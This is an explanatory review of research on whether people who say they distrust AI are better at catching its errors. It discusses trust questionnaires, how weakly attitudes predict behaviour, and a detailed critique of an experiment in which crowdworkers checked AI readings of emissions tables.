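# Does stated distrust of AI predict how well people catch AI errors?

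## The question and the terms it needs

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system's output and steps in when it is wrong. Many people who do this work, or might do it, say they distrust AI. Their distrust may be less closely linked to catching errors than one would expect, since distrust is an attitude and catching errors takes skill.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people online to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports, and to mark each reading right or wrong. The tables list greenhouse gas emissions by year and by "scope". Scope 1 covers the firm's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions such as business travel. In the example printed in the paper, the AI's reading for 2020 Scope 3 emissions is 533, which matches the table. If the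 reading had been 869, the 2019 figure one column to the left, the reviewer would have had to notice the error. The researchers wrote the "AI" readings themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They planted figures from the wrong year or scope, misspelt or invented figures, and figures that broke one of the rules on the screen, such as the rule that a value must cover the whole company.

If this reviewer said a week earlier, "I don't trust AI," can an employer who knows this expect the reviewer to miss fewer wrong figures?

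The answer matters wherever people are relied on to catch an AI's mistakes before they have consequences. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people in many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a critical, and perhaps final, safeguard. They say error detection works only if the errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available ways of intervening are effective. They don't list the overseer's opinion of AI as a condition, so if it matters, it must act indirectly, most plausibly by affecting how hard the overseer looks for errors.

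The best-known failures to catch AI errors come from lawyers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned attorneys for filing documents with citations that an AI had made up. The courts treated these filings as failures of professional checking and did not accept the faulty tool as an excuse. The paper cites a public database that listed 1,434 cases of AI-invented material in legal proceedings worldwide by mid-May 2026.

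European law also relies on human checkers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to supply them in a form that lets overseers detect malfunctions, override the output and "remain aware" of their own possible tendency to over-rely on it. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Awareness is a state of mind, and the legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard such a requirement is to enforce. A person can also be part of the process without overseeing it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) gives the example of someone who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without real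 judgement.

If people who distrust AI are better at catching its errors, an organisation could choose its reviewers with a short questionnaire, or try to make its existing staff more wary. If they aren't, the questionnaire is a waste of time, and making staff more wary might do harm.

### Attitude and behaviour

Trust and distrust are attitudes, whereas researchers use "reliance" for behaviour, meaning whether a person accepts, changes or rejects an AI's output. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) sets out this distinction for machines in general. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Stated distrust is only what a person says, in a questionnaire or an interview, about not trusting AI or its output, whether that means AI in general or one particular system.

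Lee and See use a model of behaviour from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. The operator's workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it. Trust, in Lee and See's words, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". The same obstacles can stop a distrustful reviewer, who may intend to check every figure but not have enough time.

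Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something people decide case by case. They add that someone may have to rely on a system they trust little. According to Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, some people report trusting an AI system but don't use it, while others call AI untrustworthy but are still influenced by its advice.

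Studies that blur trust and reliance are hard to compare. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, give two examples from research on explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems understandable to their users. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with a machine's help and reported that explanations increased trust, which they measured by counting how often people went along with the machine. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions and reported that explanations left trust unchanged, but they measured it with a survey scale. The results look contradictory only because both teams used the word "trust". Scharowski and colleagues warn that a researcher with only a questionnaire may wrongly assume that people will act as they answered, and that a researcher with only behavioural data may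 wrongly assume that people who follow a system trust it. Researchers who study chat logs can easily make the second mistake because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, the logs record what users type next but largely not what they privately believe.

### From distrust to a caught error

The reviewer's distrust leads to a caught error only if the reviewer doubts this particular reading, checks it, finds the mistake, and then rejects the reading.

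Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways doubt can arise. The output may look wrong because it is implausible, inconsistent or at odds with what the person already knows. Or the person may know that a certain kind of content, such as numbers, citations or medical guidance, is more prone to error or more harmful to get wrong. General distrust of AI is a further reason for doubt, but it applies equally to every output, so it doesn't help a person identify which of ten emissions figures is wrong. At most, it may prompt them to start checking.

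Stated distrust of AI sometimes predicts how well people catch its errors. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Another person might feel the same doubt but skip the check because it seems too tedious.

Checking means comparing the output with a source, a rule or one's own working, and a person can check and still miss an error. A reviewer who looks up the right row and column in a table will notice a figure from the wrong year. But the same reviewer may look just as carefully at a figure that breaks a reporting rule, see that it matches the table, and approve it. A better grasp of the rule would help there, but more distrust would not. Rejecting an output can also take effort, as in one version of the emissions task, where anyone who marked a reading wrong had to enter the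 correct value.

People can also skip the middle of the sequence. A reviewer with a low enough opinion of AI can press "Incorrect" without looking at the table, and whenever the reading is wrong, that answer will count as a caught error.

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three constructs. *Scepticism* is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. *Verification* is checking it against one or more other sources, and they separate attempted from successful verification. *Reliance* is whether the response affects the person's decision. They reviewed studies of how people deal with AI errors while pursuing their own goals, such as choosing a product or seeking medical information, and identified which of the three each study examined. Nearly all the studies measured reliance. Of the eighteen in their table, only two examined scepticism and six examined verification,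 and none covered all three.

A study that records only the final decision leaves out important information about what distrust does. It can't distinguish a distrustful reviewer who found the mistake from one who rejected the reading on principle, or a reviewer who approved a wrong figure without looking from one who looked but didn't understand the rule. An employer would want to treat these reviewers differently.

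### Missed errors and false rejections

On each item, the AI is either right or wrong and the person either accepts or rejects its output, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | AI output is right | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts it** | correct acceptance | missed error |
| **Person rejects it** | false rejection | caught error |

A *missed error* occurs when the AI is wrong and the person accepts its output. Beck and colleagues call this undercorrection, and Raees and Papangelis call it over-reliance. A *false rejection* occurs when the AI is right and the person rejects its output; the corresponding names are overcorrection and under-reliance. Each has its own rate, with its own denominator:

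- missed-error rate = missed errors ÷ all wrong outputs
- false-rejection rate = false rejections ÷ all right outputs

Accuracy is the share of all outputs, right and wrong together, that the person handled correctly.

Judging how well someone checks AI output requires both the missed-error rate and the false-rejection rate. Beck and colleagues scored each participant on seven tables, four with a wrong reading and three with a right one. Someone who rejected all seven unread would have a missed-error rate of zero, a false-rejection rate of 100 per cent and an accuracy of four out of seven, or 57 per cent. Someone who accepted all seven unread would score three out of seven, or 43 per cent. With this mix of items, blind rejection gives higher accuracy than blind acceptance, though neither person has checked anything. The order can reverse when the error rate, the share of AI outputs that are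 wrong, changes. With one wrong output in twenty, the blind rejecter is right 5 per cent of the time and the blind accepter 95 per cent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. An older definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, also includes overlooking a problem because the machine failed to flag it. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, a reluctance to use an algorithm even where it outperforms the human alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a driver who thinks little of their own bad choice of route but loses confidence in a satellite navigator that makes the same mistake.

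Automation bias produces missed errors and algorithm aversion produces false rejections, but a single entry in the table doesn't prove either one. For example, the reviewer who did not understand the reporting rule missed an error without trusting the AI too much. Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias but has no matching clause on algorithm aversion, which makes sense if the concern is harm from wrong outputs. It leaves open how much harm an overseer does by rejecting correct outputs.

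### Three possible answers

Stated distrust may make people better checkers. Distrustful reviewers would then miss fewer errors than trusting ones without rejecting more correct output, because their doubt would lead them to check the table, which shows whether the output is correct. Detection researchers would say these reviewers have higher *sensitivity*, meaning they are better at telling wrong output from right.

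Or stated distrust may have little bearing on behavior. People who say they distrust AI might still, under time pressure or out of habit, treat its output much as everyone else does. Both rates would then be about the same regardless of what people told the researchers.

The remaining possibility is that distrust lowers people's *threshold*, the amount of doubt they need before rejecting an output. They would then catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs. Whether that is better overall depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is. Researchers who report only missed errors cannot distinguish this pattern from better checking, because both reduce missed errors.

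## What distrust questionnaires measure and how much they can predict

To find out which of these patterns holds, researchers need to measure each person's distrust. In the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn and colleagues (2021) found more than 30 measures of trust. Some rely on behaviour or bodily signals such as heart rate. Researchers measure stated distrust with questionnaires, which differ in what they cover and when people fill them in.

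### Five kinds of questionnaire

| Kind | Subject of the questions | Sample item | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General attitude | AI as a whole | "AI will make this world a better place" | before the task |
| Propensity to trust | the person's own tendency to trust machines | "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" | before the task |
| Complacency potential | confidence in everyday automatic devices | whether automatic landing systems make flying safer | before the task |
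| Trust in a system | one system the person has used | "I am wary of the system" | after the task |
| Single rating | one system at this moment | how far the person trusts the system now | during the task |

Beck and colleagues used a general attitude scale in their emissions experiment. Novotny, Weber and colleagues (2025) present the scale in *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence* as six items that together measure how favourably a person sees AI. They tested it on 1,001 people in Germany and 3,091 in the United States. People with higher scores were more willing to accept several uses of AI and tended to have better digital skills, so a low score isn't a sign of technical expertise. The team built the scale for large survey panels that inform policy, according to the project's web page, LMU Munich's *Measuring attitudes towards AI*. They did not design it to predict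 how carefully someone checks a table.

The ATTARI-12, a longer scale of the same kind, shows what such items are like. Chemnitz University of Technology's *ATTARI* page lists its twelve statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four are about beliefs ("AI creates problems rather than solving them"), four are about feelings ("I am afraid of AI"), and four are about intentions ("I would rather avoid technologies that are based on AI"). Researchers reverse the scores on the six negative statements and then average all twelve.

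Propensity scales measure the respondent more than the technology. The psychologist Stephanie Merritt and colleagues published a six-item version in 2013, with statements such as "For the most part, I distrust machines." Everett and colleagues report that in England this propensity correlates at about 0.45 with the tendency to trust other people. (A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link.) Propensity therefore partly reflects how trusting someone is in general. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) treated propensity as separate from trust and left out studies that measured only propensity.

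Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman published the older complacency-potential scale in 1993 to identify people likely to stop monitoring a machine because they assume it works. Its items cover automation of the time, such as cash machines and video recorders. Merritt and colleagues published a new version in 2019 with items about monitoring itself, such as whether "constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time". Of all these questionnaires, the 2019 version has the items closest to a question about whether people check.

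To measure trust in a particular system, researchers most often use the twelve-item questionnaire that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. Five items express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable". Twelve items take too long to repeat throughout a task, so researchers tracking changes in trust usually ask a single question repeatedly.

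### Before, during or after the task

If the emissions reviewer fills in the Jian scale at the end, after finding three wrong readings, they will probably say that the system is unreliable. Reviewers who catch more errors will then tend to report more distrust, even if they all started with the same opinion of the system. In that case, the distrust is a result of the checking and did not improve it.

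The same can happen with people who check little. A reviewer who accepts every reading and never learns the right answers has seen nothing go wrong, and may well report high trust. Thomas Sheridan, an early researcher on human control of machines, suggested another reason in 1989: depending on automation raises trust because people want to trust what they depend on (recounted in Patton's 2023 *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*). *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), a study of automated driving, describes a feedback loop in which drivers' view of the automation's performance shapes their trust, and their trust shapes how they use it.

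In an experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants reported their propensity to trust before using an automated aid, rated their trust during 40 trials with it, and completed the Jian scale afterwards. Some had a more reliable aid than others. Both the aid's reliability and the person's propensity to trust predicted trust after the fortieth trial. The rating at that point therefore reflected both people's initial propensity and their experience with the aid, and a single score can't separate the two.

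Asking people about their distrust before the task shows that the distrust came first, but it doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a cautious temperament that makes someone both wary of AI and careful with tables. Questions about AI can also put people on their guard if the task follows immediately, which is why Beck and colleagues left a week between the two. Ratings during the task are harder to interpret because each one comes before the next decision but after all the earlier ones, and repeated questions about trust may remind people to be careful.

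### What people distrust

Many reasons for distrusting AI have nothing to do with its mistakes, and the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) includes several. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) reprints statements from the scale, including that organisations use AI unethically, that AI might take control of people, and that AI makes many errors. Only the last gives the emissions reviewer a reason to recheck the table. Someone who resents the companies selling AI, or objects to data centres' electricity use, can still believe that AI reads tables perfectly, and a worker might fear for their job because AI reads them so well.

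Other general scales contain even less about accuracy. None of the ATTARI-12 statements mentions errors. For *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, Grassini (2023) wrote items about AI's influence on people's lives and careers and on humanity as a whole. A five-item scale in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) includes "I trust artificial intelligence", but the other four items cover fear, job losses, and whether AI will benefit or destroy humankind.

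Everett and colleagues separate *performance trust*, the belief that a system is capable and reliable, from *moral trust*, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. The Jian scale mixes them, since "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" count towards the same score. One kind of distrust can lead to the other. A reviewer who distrusts AI companies may also disbelieve their claims about accuracy, and one who thinks chatbots "lie" has a reason to check what they say. *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (Schepman and Rodway, 2023) examines how attitudes to AI relate to distrust of corporations. But the two kinds of distrust overlap only partly, and you can't tell from a general score which one a person has.

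Doubts about accuracy also vary from one use to another. Everett and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people around the world in which respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI used to manage staff. A reviewer may similarly doubt that AI can give legal advice but expect it to read numbers correctly.

### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Most studies treat distrust as the low end of trust. Jian and colleagues concluded from people's ratings of trust-related words that the two are opposites, and researchers who use their scale usually reverse the scores on the distrust items and add them to the rest. The management scholar Roy Lewicki and colleagues argued in 1998 that trust and distrust are separate, because people can have good reasons for both at once. For example, a manager might trust a colleague's judgement but distrust their discretion.

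Questionnaire data support treating positive and negative attitudes towards AI either as separate or as a single dimension. The GAAIS has separate positive and negative subscales, and the *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2025) found the same two groups of items after dropping four of the original twenty. According to its discussion, parts of a person's attitude can be independent or even conflict. In *Attitudes towards AI* (2024), Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues object that two such subscales may only cover opposite ends of one spectrum. Their own scale, the ATTARI-12, and the six-item scale of Novotny and colleagues both fit a single dimension. The dispute is hard to settle partly because negative wording itself tends to make people answer items alike, which can produce a second group of items even where there is only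 one attitude.

When people judge a single system during a task, the evidence leans towards trust and distrust being opposite ends of one dimension. Peters and Scharlau (2025) had people classify images with advice from a simulated AI, and repeatedly asked them separate questions about trust and distrust. When average trust rose, average distrust fell. This doesn't prove that every participant treated them as opposites, because the averages could move this way even if some people felt more of both.

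Whether a questionnaire averages its positive and negative items together matters most for people with mixed feelings. On a five-point scale, someone who strongly agrees that AI has many benefits scores 5 on that item. If they also strongly agree that AI is dangerous, they score 1, because negative items are reverse-scored. Their average is 3, the same as that of someone with no opinion on either item. If strong worries make people check AI's answers, the first person should check more than the second, but a study that uses only the average can't distinguish them.

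### From a general attitude to a single act

In 1977 Ajzen and Fishbein proposed that an attitude predicts behaviour well when both concern the same action, target, context and time. Psychologists now call this the compatibility principle. A broad attitude can predict a broad pattern of behaviour, but it predicts any one act poorly.

In a classic 1979 study, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women about their attitudes to birth control and found out two years later whether they had used the pill. The more specific the question, the better the answers predicted pill use. The correlation was 0.08 for attitude to birth control in general, 0.32 for attitude to birth control pills, 0.53 for attitude to using them, and 0.57 for attitude to using them during the next two years.

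In the emissions task, the action is comparing a reading with a table, the target is this AI's figures, the context is a short paid online job, and the time is now. "AI will make this world a better place" matches almost none of these. A compatible question might be "How carefully will you check each of the AI's figures against the table?" General scales should be better at predicting a whole pattern of behaviour, such as which AI products someone buys, avoids or supports, and Novotny and colleagues found that theirs predicted acceptance of several applications.

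In 1995 the psychologist Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies in which researchers measured an attitude and then later behaviour. The average correlation was 0.38. In the few studies that compared general and specific attitudes directly, specific attitudes correlated 0.54 on average with a single behaviour, and general ones only 0.13. The 0.13 figure is more relevant to a general AI questionnaire and a single checking task. The correlation could be higher for AI, because Kraus's studies covered many kinds of behaviour and none involved checking AI.

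### How closely trust and use go together

Patton looked for studies of automation that measured both trust, by questionnaire, and *dependence*, meaning how often people used the automation or agreed with it. These studies come closer to AI checking, since the questionnaires usually measured trust in the system people were using. The 25 correlations averaged 0.15, although Patton's discussion gives 0.13. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in dependence.

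The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The 0.71 came from a study of six people, so it is weak evidence. The two correlations with the largest samples, 360 people each, were 0.30 and 0.09. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, a later version of the review, Patton and Wickens (2024) call the average correlation "quite low" and conclude that people who trust automation more don't necessarily depend on it more.

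*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found a somewhat stronger link. Dermatologists' trust in an AI system explained 5.8 per cent of the variation in how far they moved towards its advice, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. The more trusting doctors were better at following correct advice but worse at resisting incorrect advice. Neither an overall measure of reliance nor Patton's average can separate these effects, because both count agreement with a machine as dependence whether the machine is right or wrong.

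Patton also collected four correlations between trust and monitoring. In three studies, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. In the fourth study, with 45 participants, people could look up further information before accepting or rejecting the machine's suggestion, and those who trusted it more looked up more (0.35). Patton suggests that the results differ because opening and understanding extra information takes more effort than a glance. Checking an emissions figure against a table is more like the task in the fourth study, which is a reason not to assume that distrust leads to checking. However, a single result from 45 people is not enough to establish that distrust leads to less checking.

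Ratings and behaviour can also respond differently to the same change. Patton and Wickens found that more reliable automation raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. Scharowski and colleagues describe an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on them all equally. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), however, dependence rose and fell with the automation's reliability while reported trust stayed the same. One possible explanation, from a proposal that Kohn and colleagues cite, is that operators prefer manual control but are reluctant to switch to it. If so, distrust affects behaviour only when it exceeds that reluctance, and differences in distrust below that level will show up only in the questionnaire.

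### How measurement error weakens the link

Even a strong link between distrust and catching errors will look weak if a study measures either of them badly. Psychologists describe the quality of a measure by its *reliability*, the share of the differences in people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not chance. It runs from 0 to 1. In 1904 Charles Spearman worked out how much unreliable measures weaken a correlation:

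observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of scale × reliability of task)

Questionnaires are usually reliable. *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context* cites reliabilities of 0.88 and 0.83 for the two halves of the GAAIS, and reports 0.91 and 0.86 in its own sample. Short tasks are much less reliable. Beck and colleagues could score each person on only four wrong readings. A reviewer who catches half of all such errors in the long run would catch one or none of the four nearly a third of the time, and three or four equally often, so three equally skilled reviewers could easily score as poor, average and good.

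Some invented values show the effect. Suppose the true correlation between distrust and catching errors is 0.40, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85, and the task has a reliability of 0.45. The study would then be expected to find:

0.40 × √(0.85 × 0.45) ≈ 0.25

If the researchers made the task four times as long with similar items, its reliability would rise to about 0.77, according to a standard formula for lengthening tests. The expected correlation would become:

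0.40 × √(0.85 × 0.77) ≈ 0.32

The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which isn't always true. A participant in a hurry might agree with every statement in the questionnaire and then press "Correct" on every figure. If most of the statements favour AI, this person looks like a trusting reviewer who misses errors, and a few such people can make the correlation too high. Scales with equal numbers of positive and negative statements, such as the ATTARI-12, largely avoid this. In a longer task, people may also check differently towards the end because they are tired. If a scale mostly measures worry about jobs, the true correlation will be low, however many figures people check.

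With these reliabilities, a true correlation of 1 would appear as only 0.62, and nothing in the research on attitudes suggests a true correlation anywhere near 1. When people are asked about a general attitude before a short task, the observed correlation between that attitude and their performance is likely to be 0.10 to 0.20, and about 0.25 is close to the highest plausible value. A correlation of 0.40 or more would be a reason to look for another explanation, such as a trust question asked after the task.

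Correlations this small are also easy to miss. Researchers need about 120 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and about 350 to detect one of 0.15. A study of 60 people that finds no link therefore provides little evidence about whether a correlation of this size exists.

An employer would care about a reviewer's performance over thousands of figures, so noise in a short test matters less to them than noise in the questionnaire. If the true correlation is 0.40, as in the invented example, and scores follow a bell curve, a reviewer who scores in the more distrustful half of applicants would have about a 62 per cent chance of being in the better half at catching errors, compared with 50 per cent for a reviewer chosen at random.

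## An experiment in which sceptics caught more errors

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether people who distrust AI catch more of its errors, because the researchers measured attitudes beforehand and counted missed errors and false rejections separately. Participants with less favourable views of AI missed fewer errors, but the difference was modest, and the experiment can't show that their views caused it.

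The prediction came from survey research, where one worker may sort people's written answers into categories and a second then checks the sorting. Checkers tend to leave existing entries alone. In 2012, Lars Lyberg and colleagues proposed several reasons for this, including that people try to save mental effort and that liking or trusting the source of an entry can override reasoning about the entry. Beck and colleagues used the second of these reasons to predict that attitudes to AI would affect how accurately people reviewed an AI's readings and how many they corrected. They registered this prediction in advance but didn't specify a direction, so it would also have counted as confirmed if sceptics had done worse.

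### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 3,187 US residents through Prolific, a website where people do short paid tasks, and matched them to the adult population on age, sex and ethnicity. The recruits answered the six attitude questions on a seven-point scale. A week later, the researchers invited them all to what looked like an unrelated job. Only 1,230 (39 per cent) completed it, so the researchers filled the other 1,554 places with Prolific users who had never taken the survey. Fewer than half of the 2,784 participants therefore have an attitude score.

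Everyone read three screens of instructions, saw two worked examples, and reviewed the same ten tables for £1.95. They spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, or about nine minutes in all.

The researchers varied three features of the task at random, which produced eight versions.

| Feature | Two versions | Effect on the seven scored tables |
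|---|---|---|
| First three AI readings | all right, or all wrong | no clear effect |
| Marking a reading wrong | no further step, or entering the correct value | fewer rejections with the extra step |
| Bonus | none, or £0.75 for the most accurate 10 per cent | no clear effect |

The first three tables were meant to give people a good or bad first impression of the AI, so they didn't count towards anyone's score. Seeing three wrong readings in a row made almost no difference to how careful reviewers were. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either already held firm views about AI or judged each reading separately. Some reviewers may also have missed the early errors and so had no reason to think worse of the AI.

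According to a one-line summary of the study by Beck and colleagues, "who does the reviewing matters more than how the AI performs". The experiment can't establish this, because the AI's performance differed only on the first three tables. After that, everyone reviewed the same readings.

Having to enter the correct value made people reject fewer readings, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct readings. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for people without the extra step, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for other differences between participants.

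The bonus may have failed because it was too small or seemed out of reach. Or people may already have been doing their best, since some wrote to the researchers to say the work itself motivated them.

### Which errors people caught

Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures, such as those with a confused digit, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31 per cent of figures that broke a reporting rule, which a reviewer can't spot without understanding the rule.

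Lack of knowledge also led people to reject the AI's correct reading of a table published by the technology company BlackBerry. A company can calculate its Scope 2 emissions from the average emissions of the local electricity grid (the location-based method) or from those of the electricity it has contracted to buy (the market-based method). Reviewers needed to know the difference to see that the AI's reading was right, and only 21 per cent accepted it.

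This one table probably accounts for most of the false rejections in the experiment. The detection rates and the overall accuracy of about 67 per cent imply that participants rejected about a third of the correct readings. If the BlackBerry reading was one of the three correct readings that counted, as its description suggests, participants rejected it 79 per cent of the time and the other two only about 10 per cent of the time. Someone who rejected the BlackBerry reading may have studied the table carefully and settled on the wrong Scope 2 figure, so a high false-rejection rate in this experiment is not a sure sign of careless rejection.

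### How much better the sceptics did

Beck and colleagues divided the surveyed participants into four groups by attitude score. The two groups with the less favourable attitudes marked more readings as wrong than the other two. They missed fewer errors but rejected more correct readings, and were still more accurate overall. "Sceptical" is a relative term here, because someone just below the middle score might have no strong opinion of AI, or even a mildly good one.

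Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives exact figures from an earlier analysis of the same experiment. The analysis compares the half of the surveyed participants who were more favourable to AI with the more sceptical half, controlling for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and task version. The odds of missing an error were 38 per cent higher in the favourable half. The odds of falsely rejecting a correct reading were 11 per cent lower, and so were the odds of handling a reading correctly.

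Odds are hard to picture, so the table below converts these differences into approximate percentages, using the average rates in the experiment.

| | More sceptical half | More favourable half |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-error rate | 29% | 36% |
| False-rejection rate | 33% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 69% | 66% |

If the more sceptical half of reviewers and the less sceptical half each checked a hundred wrong readings, the sceptical half would miss about seven fewer, but still more than a quarter. In the experiment, each person saw four wrong readings that counted, and the sceptical half caught about one extra error for every three or four reviewers.

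The correlation between scepticism and catching errors is roughly 0.15. This is about what one would expect from a general attitude scale and a short task, and it is too weak to predict much about any single reviewer. The sceptics' higher accuracy also does not prove that they judged the readings better. Four of the seven scored readings were wrong, so a greater willingness to reject any reading would also have raised accuracy.

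Beck and colleagues don't report which kinds of error the sceptics caught more often. If they caught more wrong digits and wrong columns, a natural explanation would be that they compared the figures with the table more closely. An advantage on figures that broke the rules would be harder to interpret, because sceptics might have read the rules more carefully or might have rejected figures they were unsure about.

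### Whether attitude was the strongest predictor

Beck and colleagues call attitudes to AI "the strongest predictor of performance, surpassing demographic factors in importance" in the abstract of the version published in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. They make the same claim in the abstract of the 2025 version, but the regression results in the thesis don't support it.

The next table gives some of Beck's coefficients, which are differences in log odds. Numbers further from zero mean larger differences. A positive number in the last column means the first group in the row missed more errors.

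| Comparison | Accuracy | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| More favourable half vs more sceptical half | −0.12 | +0.32 |
| Slowest quarter vs fastest quarter | +0.28 | −0.63 |
| Aged 35–54 vs aged 18–34 | +0.08 | −0.21 |
| Men vs women | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Black vs Asian participants | −0.35 | +0.74 |
| Black vs white participants | −0.25 | +0.50 |

Time spent on the task had about twice as large a coefficient as attitude. The fastest quarter of participants missed roughly 44 per cent of errors and everyone else about 30 per cent. That gap is 14 percentage points, compared with seven for attitude. Ethnicity also had larger coefficients than attitude, which contradicts the claim about demographic factors. Beck's analysis compares each ethnic group with Asian participants, but the gap between Black and white participants is also larger than the attitude gap. Beck doesn't explain the ethnic differences,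 and a sample of volunteers from one website is a poor basis for conclusions about whole populations. Attitude did have a larger coefficient than age or sex.

The original claim has some merit. Time spent is part of how people do the task, and an employer can't know it in advance, so it could reasonably be left out of a list of personal characteristics. Dividing people into two halves also discards information about how strongly they feel, so comparing the most sceptical quarter with the most favourable quarter would probably show a larger gap. The later analysis by Beck and colleagues uses four attitude groups but still finds differences by time, age and ethnicity. To rank the predictors properly, the researchers would need to show how much worse their predictions become without each one, and they don't report such a test.

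The gap in missed errors between the two attitude groups was larger than the effect of the extra step. Neither the bonus nor the first three readings, which the researchers also varied, had a clear effect.

In the coefficients for time, only the fastest quarter did worse, and the other three were about equally accurate. Spending a minimum amount of time on the tables seems to have helped, while extra time beyond that did not. This may explain why Beck and colleagues also report almost no correlation between time and accuracy (below 0.04). An ordinary correlation measures a steady rise, so it can easily miss this pattern, especially if a few people leave a table open while they do something else.

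### Other explanations for the link

The researchers randomly assigned the bonus, the extra step and the first three readings, but could not assign people's attitudes, so sceptics and enthusiasts may differ in other ways that affect checking. The analysis accounts for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but not for education, skill at reading tables or knowledge of emissions reporting. If a cautious temperament explains the link, making someone more distrustful would not improve their checking.

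Skill with computers is a less likely explanation, because people who score as favourable on this attitude scale tend to have better digital skills. If skill made any difference, it should have helped the enthusiasts.

A comparison group without AI would have helped to separate these possibilities. If some participants had read the emissions figures from the tables themselves, and the sceptics among them had also made fewer mistakes, their advantage would have come from skill or care, not from distrust of AI. Another group could have reviewed the same readings but been told they came from a human colleague. If the sceptics' advantage had disappeared in that group, it would have pointed to distrust of AI in particular, whereas if it had remained, it would have suggested a general reluctance to trust other people's figures. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group without AI readings.

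They also report no test of whether sceptics spent longer checking, although they recorded the time each person spent on every table. In the regression, the attitude gap remains among people who spent similar amounts of time, so longer work can't explain all of it. Sceptics may have used the same time better, for example by looking up the right cell instead of rereading the question, or they may have needed less doubt before they rejected a reading.

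However, time on the task is a rough measure of checking, because it includes time spent puzzling over the rules and time away from the screen. In the versions with the extra step, it also includes time spent entering a new value for each rejected reading. Some of the link between time and caught errors could therefore arise because rejecting readings takes time, not because spending more time helps people catch errors.

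The result may also reflect who returned for the task. Most people who took the survey didn't, and Beck and colleagues don't report whether those who returned had different attitudes from the rest. If the returning sceptics were more conscientious than the returning enthusiasts, the sceptics would look better at checking even if distrust had no effect.

If the 1,554 people recruited without the survey held the usual mixture of views, their results should fall about midway between those of the sceptical and favourable halves. But in Beck's figures, they were as accurate as the favourable half. They missed about 34 per cent of errors, which was also closer to the favourable half's rate, although they rejected correct readings almost as often as the sceptics did.

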